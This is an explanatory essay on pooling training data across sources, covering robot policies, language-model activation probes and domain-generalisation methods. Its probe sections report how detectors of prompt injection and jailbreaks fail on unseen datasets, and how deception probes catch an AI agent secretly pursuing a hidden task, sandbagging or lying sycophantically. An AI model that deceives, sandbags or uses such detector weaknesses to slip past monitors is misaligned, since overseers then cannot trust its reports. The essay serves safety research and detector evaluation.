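A robot policy is a model that takes in camera images and outputs the robot's next movement. A generalist policy also takes a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and is meant to handle many tasks, ideally on several kinds of robot. Developers mostly train these policies to imitate recorded demonstrations. Recording is slow because someone usually has to operate a physical robot, so few laboratories can collect enough demonstrations alone.

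### Open X-Embodiment

In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) merged 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, containing more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. For training, they chose one camera view per dataset and converted every action into seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening. They did not align the coordinate axes, and the numbers are positions in some datasets and velocities in others. The same seven numbers can therefore produce very different motions on two robots. Information about which hospital took an X-ray is mostly a nuisance, but a pooled robot policy must have some information about the data's source to move each robot correctly.

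Their experiments used data from nine robot arms and two existing designs: RT-1, with 35 million parameters, and the much larger RT-2, with 55 billion and pretraining on web images and text. On five small datasets, they compared a pooled RT-1 with the method that each dataset's creators had developed for it. The pooled model won on four, and its average success rate was 50% higher in relative terms. On larger datasets, pooling made RT-1 worse:

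| Robot and place | Creators' method | RT-1, one dataset | RT-1, pooled | RT-2, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX, Stanford | 13% | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX, Berkeley | 13% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google robot | not tested | 92% | 73% | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that RT-1 was too small to fit all the pooled data. RT-2 did better, but its web pretraining may have helped as much as its size.

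The best evidence for pooling came from testing the Google robot on tasks that appeared only in Bridge, a dataset recorded on the WidowX arm. RT-2 succeeded 27.3% of the time when its robot data came only from the Google robot, and 75.8% when it trained on the pooled data. Removing Bridge from the pool lowered the success rate to 42.8%, which indicates that much of the gain came from the WidowX demonstrations. On unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and environments, pooling made almost no difference (62% without it and 61% with it). No test used a robot from outside the pool.

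### Small islands of data

Two years later, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found policies that failed at this kind of transfer. In a simulator, they asked three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, which is a Bridge task. All three instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in the Google robot's data.

Xing and colleagues blame two features of the merged data: each sub-dataset has little variety, and the sub-datasets differ greatly from one another. They measured both in 27 sub-datasets, using features that pretrained networks extracted from the first image of each recording. Their measure of variety is

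diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t × d²)

where d is the distance between the features of two images from the same sub-dataset, and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. With t = 20, an identical pair contributes 1 to the average, a pair with d² = 0.1 contributes 0.14, and a pair with d² = 0.5 contributes almost nothing. A low score therefore means that many images are near-duplicates. The measure of disparity is the same except that it compares images from different sub-datasets.

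Every robot sub-dataset was far less diverse than standard image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, a newer robot dataset designed for variety, was less diverse than those collections by several orders of magnitude. The disparity results depended on t. Images from different laboratories are seldom nearly the same, but they are also seldom very different, because most show an indoor tabletop.

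The tasks barely overlap either. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset, and only 13 of the 351 pairs of sub-datasets (3.7%) share any tasks. These figures probably understate the overlap, because the count appears to treat different wordings of an instruction as different tasks.

### How much the camera reveals about the task

Merging the two photographers' collections could cancel a shortcut because both contained cows and horses. But if one laboratory records only drawers and another records only cups, no recording shows a cup from the first laboratory's camera angle. Once the datasets are merged, the camera angle can help a policy identify the task, which it could not do in either dataset alone.

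Xing and colleagues calculate how useful it is for two equally large sources that share no tasks and no camera angles. Within each source, task and angle are independent. In the merged data, the angle reveals the source, which is worth one bit of information about the task. They divide this by the average entropy of the task and the angle, where entropy measures how varied something is in bits. The result is

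strength of the link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of four entropies, one for the tasks and one for the angles in each source. If each source has one task and one angle, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the angle gives the task away completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each source, C is 8 and the link is 1/3.

However, the angle still provides one bit of information in the second case. Variety within a source leaves the policy with more to learn from the instruction, but the policy can still identify the source from the angle.

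Adding more isolated sources makes the camera angle a stronger clue to the task. With m equally large sources that share no tasks or angles, the angle gives log₂ m bits of information about the task, or about 4.8 bits for 27 sources. If each source has four tasks and four angles, the normalized mutual information between angle and task rises from 0.33 with two sources to 0.70 with 27.

The link weakens when both sources share a task. Suppose the first laboratory records task A from the left and the second records task B from the right, so the link is 1. If half of each laboratory's recordings are then of a third task, C, the link falls to 0.4. The policy can no longer tell from the left camera's view whether the task is A or C, so it has to use the instruction.

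Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit on the link between task and camera angle when sources overlap. The limit falls to zero when every task and every angle appears in both sources, but this is wrong if the sources use them in different proportions. Suppose one laboratory records task A 90% of the time and uses the left camera 90% of the time, while the other laboratory does so only 10% of the time in each case. Both have both tasks and both cameras, but 82% of the merged data still pairs task A with the left camera or the other task with the other camera. Overlap therefore works best when the proportions are also balanced. The pneumonia hospitals had the same kind of problem, since both had sick and healthy patients but in very different proportions.

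### Controlled tests in simulation

To test the two causes, Xing and colleagues used a simulated arm that moves a bowl onto a plate. Each training set combined two sub-datasets, each with its own bowl positions and range of camera angles. They then tested the policy with the pairings swapped, showing it the first sub-dataset's bowl positions from the second's camera angles and vice versa. A policy that relied on the camera angle would reach for the wrong place.

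They tested three policies: MiniVLA, π0, and Diffusion Policy. π0's developers had already pretrained it on large robot datasets, and Diffusion Policy takes no instructions. Widening the range of angles within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced shortcut use in all three. Policies that had never succeeded on the swapped pairings sometimes succeeded after these changes. More bowl positions also helped the two policies that take instructions, but not Diffusion Policy.

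Other explanations could account for part of these gains. Each bowl position had 200 demonstrations, so going from one position per sub-dataset to five also increased the training data from 400 demonstrations to 2,000. Widening the angle ranges brought the training views closer to the test views, which would make the test easier even for a policy that had never used the shortcut.

An experiment by Xing and colleagues shows how more variety in training data can hurt a policy. They started with ten tasks and two viewpoints, then gave each task its own viewpoint. This raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten, but each one now identified a single task instead of narrowing the choice to five. MiniVLA's success rate on swapped pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

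Something similar happens by accident in real collections. In one of the Berkeley datasets in Open X-Embodiment, people moved around in the background while the laboratory worked through its tasks, so the background changed along with the task.

### Adding a bridge on a real robot

Xing and colleagues then fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with two cameras. The left camera recorded 20 demonstrations in which the arm put a tissue bag on a plate, and the right camera recorded 20 in which it moved a snack bag. Both bags were always on the table, so only the instruction and the camera angle indicated which one to move.

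The researchers tested the policy with the cameras swapped and tried two remedies. The first added demonstrations with a third object, recorded by both cameras. The second used an image-generating model to show each existing demonstration from the other camera's angle. People watched every trial and scored it 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous case and 0 for none.

| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
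|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.60 | 20% |
| Plus a third object from both angles | 0 | 75% |
| Plus generated views | 0.15 | 55% |

As the calculation for task C predicts, the third object's demonstrations helped even though they never showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. But those demonstrations also gave the policy more data, and Xing and colleagues did not test a third object shown from only one angle. The generated views are useful evidence because they reduced the shortcut without new demonstrations.

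With ten trials per condition, the difference between the two remedies could be due to chance. The test also used only new combinations of cameras and objects already seen in training, so it doesn't show that bridging helps with a third camera.

In another experiment, the object, the camera and the tablecloth all changed together. Digitally swapping the objects between scenes lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm. In a simulator, where the swaps were harder to do cleanly, the score fell only from 1.0 to 0.68.

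### Different policies, different shortcuts

Ordinary tests can miss this problem. *LangForce* (2026) trained one policy with instructions and another without them, then tested both on 24 simulated kitchen tasks similar to those in training. The policy with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the one without them 44.6%, because the policies could infer most of what they needed to know from the scenes alone. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) likewise found that policies given an empty or changed instruction still carried out the task they had learned for that scene.

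Whether a policy takes the shortcut depends on the model as well as the training data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, repeated the simulated camera-angle experiment with more policies. At the largest difference in angle, π0 followed the angle instead of the instruction in 99% of swapped trials and its successor π0.5 in 100%, but a smaller policy called SmolVLA never did. When they replaced SmolVLA's vision-language network with an older version, it followed the angle in 45% of swapped trials. The original SmolVLA avoided the shortcut but still succeeded at the task in only 10% of swapped trials.

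The results for π0 and π0.5 also show that pretraining on a large, varied pool does not protect a policy if developers later fine-tune it on two isolated sources. Gerigk and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising visual features that reveal the task, which raised π0's success on swapped trials from 0% to 48%.

However, a policy that avoids one shortcut can still take another. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) left a scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. This time SmolVLA followed the scene and did the original task. The π family followed the instruction, but reached for where the requested object had been in training instead of where it was now. Testing only for shortcuts based on the scene could miss the π family's failure.

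### Pairing robots and weighting datasets

Paired demonstrations, in which two robots do the same task in the same setting with similar movements, can help a policy transfer to a new robot. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, adapted π0.5 to a new robot using 50 demonstrations from that robot and data from others. Success improved steadily with more varied camera angles and scenes, but rose only from 42% to 44% with more varied arms and grippers. Pairing helped more with new bodies. Replacing part of the Open X-Embodiment data with paired demonstrations raised success by an average of 19 percentage points in simulation and more than 20 on real robots. The amount of data from other robots stayed the same, so quantity can't explain the gain.

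Adding robot data without such links can lower a policy's success rate. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) added recordings from other real robots to Open X-Embodiment, and success fell to 73.8%. Then adding simulated recordings lowered it to 72.1%. All the data used the same action format, but the experiment doesn't show whether shortcuts caused the decline.

When two robots are closely related, the benefit of pooling may depend on how well the policy already works. *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?* (2026) merged data from two generations of the same robot. On the older robot, pooling raised the success rate for inserting a flower from 50.0% to 78.3% but didn't improve the rate for grasping a pen, which was already 88.3%. Tasks with very low starting success rates didn't measurably improve either.

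Developers can also change how much weight each dataset gets in training. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) used a small policy to find which of seven robot datasets had the most room for improvement, then gave those more weight. This is a form of group-robust training, which a later section examines. Weighting the datasets by size gave an average success rate of 64.1%, because one table-wiping dataset made up half the recordings. Equal weights gave 68.4%, and the learned weights gave 76.2%. Success on the worst dataset rose from 51.4% with equal weights to 68.5% with the learned weights.

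These tests cover only the seven datasets in the pool, and no task in them appears on more than one robot. A policy could therefore infer much of the task from the robot it sees, and changing the weights cannot add the missing combinations of robot and task. Testing whether the policy follows instructions would require, for example, asking the arm that only inserted pegs and handled mugs to open a drawer.

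## Detectors that read a language model's internal activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then revises these numbers in a series of layers. The numbers are the model's activations, and Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 4,096 of them for each token at each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes some of these activations as its input. It computes

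probability = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, the weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training a probe leaves the language model unchanged. Running one costs very little, because the model computes the activations anyway.

Pooling can only change how much weight a probe puts on the language model's existing features. It can't give the model new ones, so it can do less for a probe than for an X-ray network or a robot policy.

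### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

Some developers use probes to flag malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content, attempts to override a model's safety rules, and instructions hidden in an e-mail that an AI agent reads. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity pooled 18 public datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged one tiny dataset into a larger, nearly identical one, leaving 17 datasets to withhold one at a time.

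| Language model | In-pool AUC | LODO AUC | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranked a benign prompt above a malicious one in 0.4% of in-pool pairs and 8.8% of LODO pairs. Using the much larger Llama-3.3-70B did not help. Its LODO AUC was 0.910, which means the probe misranked 9.0% of pairs.

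Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. In these eleven, as in the COVID-19 collections, any feature that identifies a prompt's dataset also identifies its label. One dataset, for example, consists of attempts to extract a password, and every prompt comes with the same instruction to keep the password secret. A probe that flags any prompt with this instruction would classify the whole dataset correctly, but it would also flag an innocent question to a system with the same instruction.

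Based on the published dataset sizes and shares of malicious prompts, a detector that recognised only which of the 17 datasets a prompt came from would reach an AUC of about 0.97 by ranking prompts by their dataset's malicious share. It would reach an accuracy of about 90% by guessing each dataset's more common label. An in-pool AUC of 0.996 is therefore weak evidence that a probe can recognise an attack.

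The activations contain this source signal. Fomin trained a classifier to predict which dataset each prompt came from. It was right for 89.1% of prompts using the same activations as the main probe and 96.6% using a more detailed set of features, compared with 14% for always guessing the largest dataset.

### Datasets with both labels

If single-label datasets fully explained the gap, it should disappear on datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts. The table shows the six datasets that come with an official test set. Each in-pool figure is the accuracy on that test set, and each LODO figure comes from a different sample of the same dataset.

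| Dataset | Share malicious | In-pool accuracy | LODO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Jayavibhav dataset has the largest gap, 25 points, even though recognising that an example comes from it gives no information about its label. Fomin puts the average gap at 12.5 points across the five mixed datasets that are not almost entirely malicious.

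The best cut-off varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets, but a poor cut-off can't explain the result on Jayavibhav, where the default of 0.5 was nearly as good as the best one. Two other explanations seem plausible, but the study's results don't distinguish between them. The compilers of a mixed dataset may have taken its malicious and benign prompts from different places, so that the two groups differ in style. Or compilers of different datasets may have defined "malicious" differently, which would be concept shift. Deepset, for instance, includes attempts to make a model politically biased, which other compilers might not have counted as attacks.

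The score also depends heavily on which dataset is withheld. *Latent Undertow* repeated the test with 29 datasets and found that the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 across withheld datasets, compared with 0.01 across in-pool tests. Part of this spread comes from the fixed cut-off, because most of the datasets have only one label, and a probe that leans slightly towards "benign" will do very well on some and very badly on others. Results also vary between language models in ways that are hard to predict. In Fomin's tests, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the prompts in one withheld dataset, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them.

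A probe with a large gap can still be useful. Fomin compared the LODO probe with Llama Guard, a detector from Meta, with both set to flag 3% of the prompts in the benign datasets. The probe caught 60% of the instructions hidden in other data, compared with 27% for Llama Guard. Llama Guard did better on openly harmful requests, its specialty, catching 97% compared with 64% for the probe.

### Coefficient retention

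To look for shortcuts, Fomin needed features that people can interpret, but a single activation usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. For Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time.

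Fomin fitted a probe to these features using all the datasets, then refitted it with each dataset left out. A feature's coefficient retention is

retention = the lowest value, over all left-out datasets, of (weight without that dataset) / (weight with all datasets)

Here is an invented example with three datasets:

| Feature | Weight with all | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
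| Asks the model to ignore its rules | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Mentions a password | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first feature keeps at least 90% of its weight whichever dataset is removed. The second loses nearly all its weight without dataset C, so C was almost the only reason the detector treated passwords as suspicious. If removing a dataset changes the sign of a feature's weight, the feature counted as evidence of an attack only because that dataset was in the pool.

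Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama-3.1-8B count would be 7 with a threshold of 0.3 and 28 with a threshold of 0.7. Six of the 14 shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so a simple check of how well each feature separates the labels would have missed them.

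Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious, though. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will lose its weight when the dataset is left out, just as the password feature does. Retention measures how much a feature depends on one dataset, and someone still has to judge whether that dependence is a problem.

When Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts, the average LODO AUC on the mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

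### Seven remedies

Fomin then tried seven standard ways of making a classifier depend less on its sources. The table shows how much each one changed accuracy on withheld datasets from the starting point of 81.8% on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Penalising features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best reveal the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
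| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 |
| Deleting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to closing the gap. Fomin did not tune them exhaustively, so better versions may exist. The penalty also had inconsistent effects, raising accuracy by 13 points on one dataset and lowering it by 9 on another.

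The second row is the most informative. Fomin removed the 16 directions (weighted combinations of activations) that were most useful for identifying a prompt's source dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one withheld dataset and fell by 34 on another. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect (−0.02 points on average). The directions that identify the dataset also made up 9.2% of the probe's weights, compared with 0.4% for random ones. So some of the information that identifies the dataset also helps indicate whether a prompt is malicious. The COVID-19 collections had the same problem in an extreme form.

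### Sources from a single pipeline

Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, found a much smaller gap. Their detector, PolicyGuard-4B, is a small language model fine-tuned to read text, not a probe. It takes a rule, such as a ban on submitting a form with empty mandatory fields, and a list of the actions an AI agent took on a website, and classifies whether the agent broke the rule. The dataset has about 60,000 pairs of rules and action lists from five simulated sites: a forum, a map, a code-hosting service, a shop and the shop's administration pages.

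When Wen and colleagues withheld each site in turn, accuracy averaged 93.3% on the sites used for training and 90.8% on the withheld site. The drop ranged from 1.9 to 3.4 points. They argue that a model relying on the quirks of particular sites would have lost much more accuracy.

That argument holds for quirks that differ between sites, but the five sites also have a lot in common. The same agent produced the actions in the same simulated environment, GPT-4o drafted the rules, and gpt-oss-120B labeled most of the pairs after people had labeled a sample. If gpt-oss-120B tends to mislabel pairs involving a certain kind of rule, it does so on all five sites, and a detector that learns the same error will pass the LODO test.

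Wen and colleagues asked people to relabel 287 pairs, and their labels matched the automatic ones 89.8% of the time. PolicyGuard-4B agrees with the automatic labels on an unseen site about as often as people do. At that level of agreement, it is hard to tell whether the model has learned the rules or has learned to imitate the automatic labeler.

Some of the transfer is probably real. Before fine-tuning, the same 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% on the standard test, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 90.5% without any training on this dataset, so the labels must mostly follow from an ordinary reading of the rules. The task also suits pooling because the rule is part of the input and every site has both violations and non-violations, so recognising the site doesn't reveal the label.

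Even so, a LODO score from sources with a common origin is likely to be too high. Fomin's data shows how large the effect can be. Two of the 17 prompt datasets consist of openly harmful requests and closely resemble each other. The probe caught 71.1% of these requests when one of the two datasets was withheld from training at a time, but only 44.6% when both were withheld. A comparable test of PolicyGuard-4B would need a site where another agent took the actions and people wrote the rules and labels.

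### Probes for true and false statements

Other researchers use probes to detect whether a statement is true, or at least whether the language model represents it as true. Such a probe could detect when a model states something it represents as false. Here too, early probes did well on the dataset they were trained on but badly on others.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested whether training on more datasets would help. They collected 49 datasets from 17 tasks, such as answering questions, summarising articles and turning tables into text. Each example paired a question or source text with a correct or incorrect answer. They trained detectors on the activations of Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, using 41 datasets from 14 tasks, and tested them on eight from the other three tasks.

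They used logistic regression and a simpler probe whose weights were the average activations for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones. The table gives the average accuracy on the eight test datasets, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, one popular dataset | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
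| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| The same, plus the test dataset's own training examples | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Pooling improved accuracy on unseen tasks by 15 to 20 points. It also beat asking the language model whether the answer was correct, which scored 64.8%. Logistic regression gained nearly eight more points when the pool included the test dataset, but the difference of averages gained only two. The difference of averages is a simpler probe that can't adapt as closely to each source, so training on the test dataset helped it less.

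The paper compares against only one single-dataset probe, so part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions, which are an unusual kind of falsehood.

The test may also make training on pooled datasets look more effective than it is. For most of the datasets that required a written answer, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write convincing false answers, while the correct ones came from the original data. A probe that recognised GPT-4's style could then do well on several unseen tasks without detecting truth. GPT-4's style can't explain the results on multiple-choice datasets, where the wrong answers came from the original questions.

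### More datasets or more examples

Liu and colleagues next varied the number of tasks in the pool from one to 14. Accuracy on the unseen tasks generally rose as they added more. When they kept all 41 datasets and varied the number of training examples from each, ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

This result comes closer than most of the earlier cases to separating variety from quantity. The probe trained on ten examples from each of 41 datasets did far better than the one trained on TruthfulQA, although its 410 examples were fewer than the 800 that a single dataset could supply. However, beyond these ten, Liu and colleagues also used 100 labeled validation examples per dataset to choose which parts of the language model the probe should read.

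A linear probe may need few examples because it has few parameters to fit. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole language model, a more flexible method that gained more from varied training data. It did worse than the probes when trained on one task but better when trained on all 14, reaching 77.7%.

Later work with larger models suggests that the number of examples does matter for harder tests. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 163,016 conversations in 28 families, labeled by whether the model's last reply contradicts something it has grounds to believe. They tested probes on SHADE-Arena, in which an AI agent does an assigned task while secretly pursuing another. They increased the training set from about 3,000 conversations to 153,000 while keeping all 28 families, or from roughly 100 conversations per family to 5,500. Performance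 was still improving at the largest size.

The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues stopped at 800 examples per dataset and used simple probes on small models, while Hollinsworth and colleagues also used probes that combine many layers and tokens. The later experiment didn't vary the number of families separately, so it doesn't show that more data can substitute for more varied data.

Their best probe reached an AUC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, slightly above the 0.977 of the best detector that read only the agent's actions. The design of the pool probably contributed to this strong result on an unseen source. In many of the families, the model gives an honest or dishonest answer, a user asks whether it was accurate, and the model replies honestly or dishonestly. All four combinations occur, so a probe cannot infer the label from a "yes" or from an earlier lie.

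Scoring similarly runs the probe on the conversation twice, once with "yes" and once with "no" as the reply to a question about the model's conduct, and the detector uses the difference between the two scores. Anything in the earlier text that raises both scores equally cancels out, which should include much of the source signal. But the test then shares its question-and-answer format with most of the training data, so it differs less from that data than the agent's task suggests.

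### Truth and obedience

Most other recent tests on unseen datasets have been less encouraging. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task generally failed on others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple facts was nearly perfect, from the fourth layer onwards, on similar facts. But in layers 4 to 10 it had an AUC of about 0 on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France", so it labeled true statements as false and false ones as true. It worked on both kinds of statement in the middle layers. An in-pool test on plain facts would not have shown which layers worked on both.

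Activations often contain the information a probe needs for a new dataset, even when the probe fails on it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested deception probes on three unseen datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The AUCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained on each dataset's own examples, using only a simplified version of the activations, scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the original probes had learned the wrong direction.

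von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified one thing that probes learn instead of truth. Language models usually obey instructions and usually tell the truth, so the two go together in most training data. To separate them, the researchers set tasks such as adding 7 and 6 and giving the answer in square brackets. They then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. A probe that tracks obedience will rate the wrong answer as more truthful.

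They also had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In one version, the true answers followed an ordinary system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the false answers followed the character's prompt, so a probe could separate them by the prompt alone. In the other, both followed the character's prompt. The table shows AUCs on Llama-3.3-70B for four of the eight earlier probes and a new one.

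| Training data | Character test, different prompts | Character test, same prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts, with orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe: simple facts plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

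The second and third probes fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The probe with by far the most training data did worst on the obedience test, where it ranked the wrong answer higher about 97% of the time. The extra data did not help because all of it contained the same correlation.

The new probe's training data adds questions where the system prompt orders the model to answer wrongly, so the true answer is the disobedient one. These questions make up a third of the data and break the correlation, as the second photographer's pictures of cows in barns did. The new probe also trained on one more topic than the simple-facts probe, so the added questions may not account for the whole improvement.

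The researchers designed this training data with obedience in mind, so a perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. The character test is better evidence because none of the training examples involve playing a character. But removing the known shortcuts doesn't guarantee success. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 on the character test with the same prompt. von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounding features probably remain.

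*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single probe trained on all its data sources, including some with opposite correlations, did about as well on each kind of data as the best specialised probe. Probes trained on just one of five kinds of truth, such as logical, fictional or ethical, worked well on the other four but failed on sycophantic lies (AUC about 0.55), in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on statements from a model told to be dishonest had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, because obeying the instruction in its training data meant making false statements.

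This was an in-pool test, so it doesn't show that pooling would find weights that work for a new kind of lie.

Ying and colleagues also found a measure that predicts almost perfectly how well a probe will transfer. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, it is

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

where Σ describes how the activations vary together in the test data. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for a standard measure of whether two sets of weights point the same way. A developer can't use it to forecast performance on an unseen source, though, because w_B comes from a probe trained on labeled examples from the test dataset.

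Varied material within a single dataset may also help. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a probe trained on definitions of words from many subjects transferred better than one trained on the locations of cities.

### A few examples from the target

A developer who can label a few examples from the new source may need much less variety in the rest of the training data. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* by fine-tuning LLaMA-30B to judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. This is a reward model, not a probe, because training also changes the language model. They kept the training set at 650 examples and replaced 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% or 35% of them with examples from the target dataset.

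In most of the cases tested, six target examples out of 650 completely changed how the model behaved on the target. One case tested for sycophancy after the model had been trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions. That original data did little to distinguish correct responses from agreeable ones, and a few target examples were enough to make the distinction.

One shortcut persisted much longer. In one source dataset, the better response was always the shorter one, while in the target it was always the longer one. The model still preferred short responses when 10% of its training examples (65) came from the target. Its training error was almost zero by then, so Clymer and colleagues suggest that it memorised the exceptions before it stopped relying on length. Puli and colleagues' linear model did the same with a similar share of exceptions.

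Target examples can also influence a test through the choice of probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on small sets of facts and tested them on ten deception datasets, none of which supplied training data. But the researchers used 50 labeled examples from each of three of those datasets to pick the probe that worked best on average. Although they left these examples out of the final test, those three datasets were no longer completely unseen sources.

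Fomin's seven remedies used no examples from the withheld dataset, so they don't show whether a few dozen labeled prompts from that dataset would narrow the gap in detecting malicious prompts. A company that deploys such a detector could find out by labeling some of its own users' prompts, adding a few to the training pool and keeping the rest for testing.

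## Whether special training methods beat plain pooling

Plain pooling ignores the source of each training example, which developers usually know. Many training methods use this information to steer a model away from shortcuts. Some of the seven remedies that failed for detectors of malicious prompts used it too, but they could only reweight a language model's existing features. Researchers have compared such methods more widely on images, in a field called domain generalisation, where plain pooling is called empirical risk minimisation.

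### Three objectives

Let R_e(f) be the average loss of a rule f on source e. Plain pooling minimises the average of these losses, weighted by the size of each source. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest one instead:

minimise over f: max over e of R_e(f)

In group DRO, the developer repeatedly measures the loss on each source during training, gives more weight to the sources with higher losses, and updates the model on the reweighted data. This helps when a useful source is too small to affect the average. Suppose the second photographer, whose backgrounds agree with the label only 15% of the time, supplies a tenth of the pool. A model trained with plain pooling then relies on the background, which predicts the wrong label for 5% of the first photographer's pictures and 85% of the second's. Shape is wrong for 20% of each photographer's pictures, so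 its worst error is lower and a model trained with group DRO relies on shape. But if the second photographer's backgrounds agree with the label 85% of the time, the background's worst error is only 15%, and the model still relies on the background under group DRO.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) seeks features for which a single classifier is the best one in every source. Let Φ be the function that turns an input into features, and w the weights of a classifier that uses them:

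minimise over Φ and w: average over e of R_e(w, Φ), provided that w minimises R_e(w, Φ) in every source

The background fails this condition because it agrees with the label 95% of the time in source 1 and 85% in source 2, so the best classifier based on it would be 95% confident in the first source and 85% confident in the second. With shape, the best classifier would be 80% confident in both, so IRM uses shape, even though the background is more accurate in each source.

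The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so developers replace it with a penalty:

minimise over Φ and w: average over e of [R_e + λ × (slope of R_e with respect to w)²]

The slope is zero where w is the best classifier for that source. A pooled classifier that uses only the background is 90% confident, which gives slopes of −0.05 and +0.05 and an average squared slope of 0.0025. Its log-loss is 0.325, compared with 0.500 for shape, so the penalty makes shape better only if λ is above about 70.

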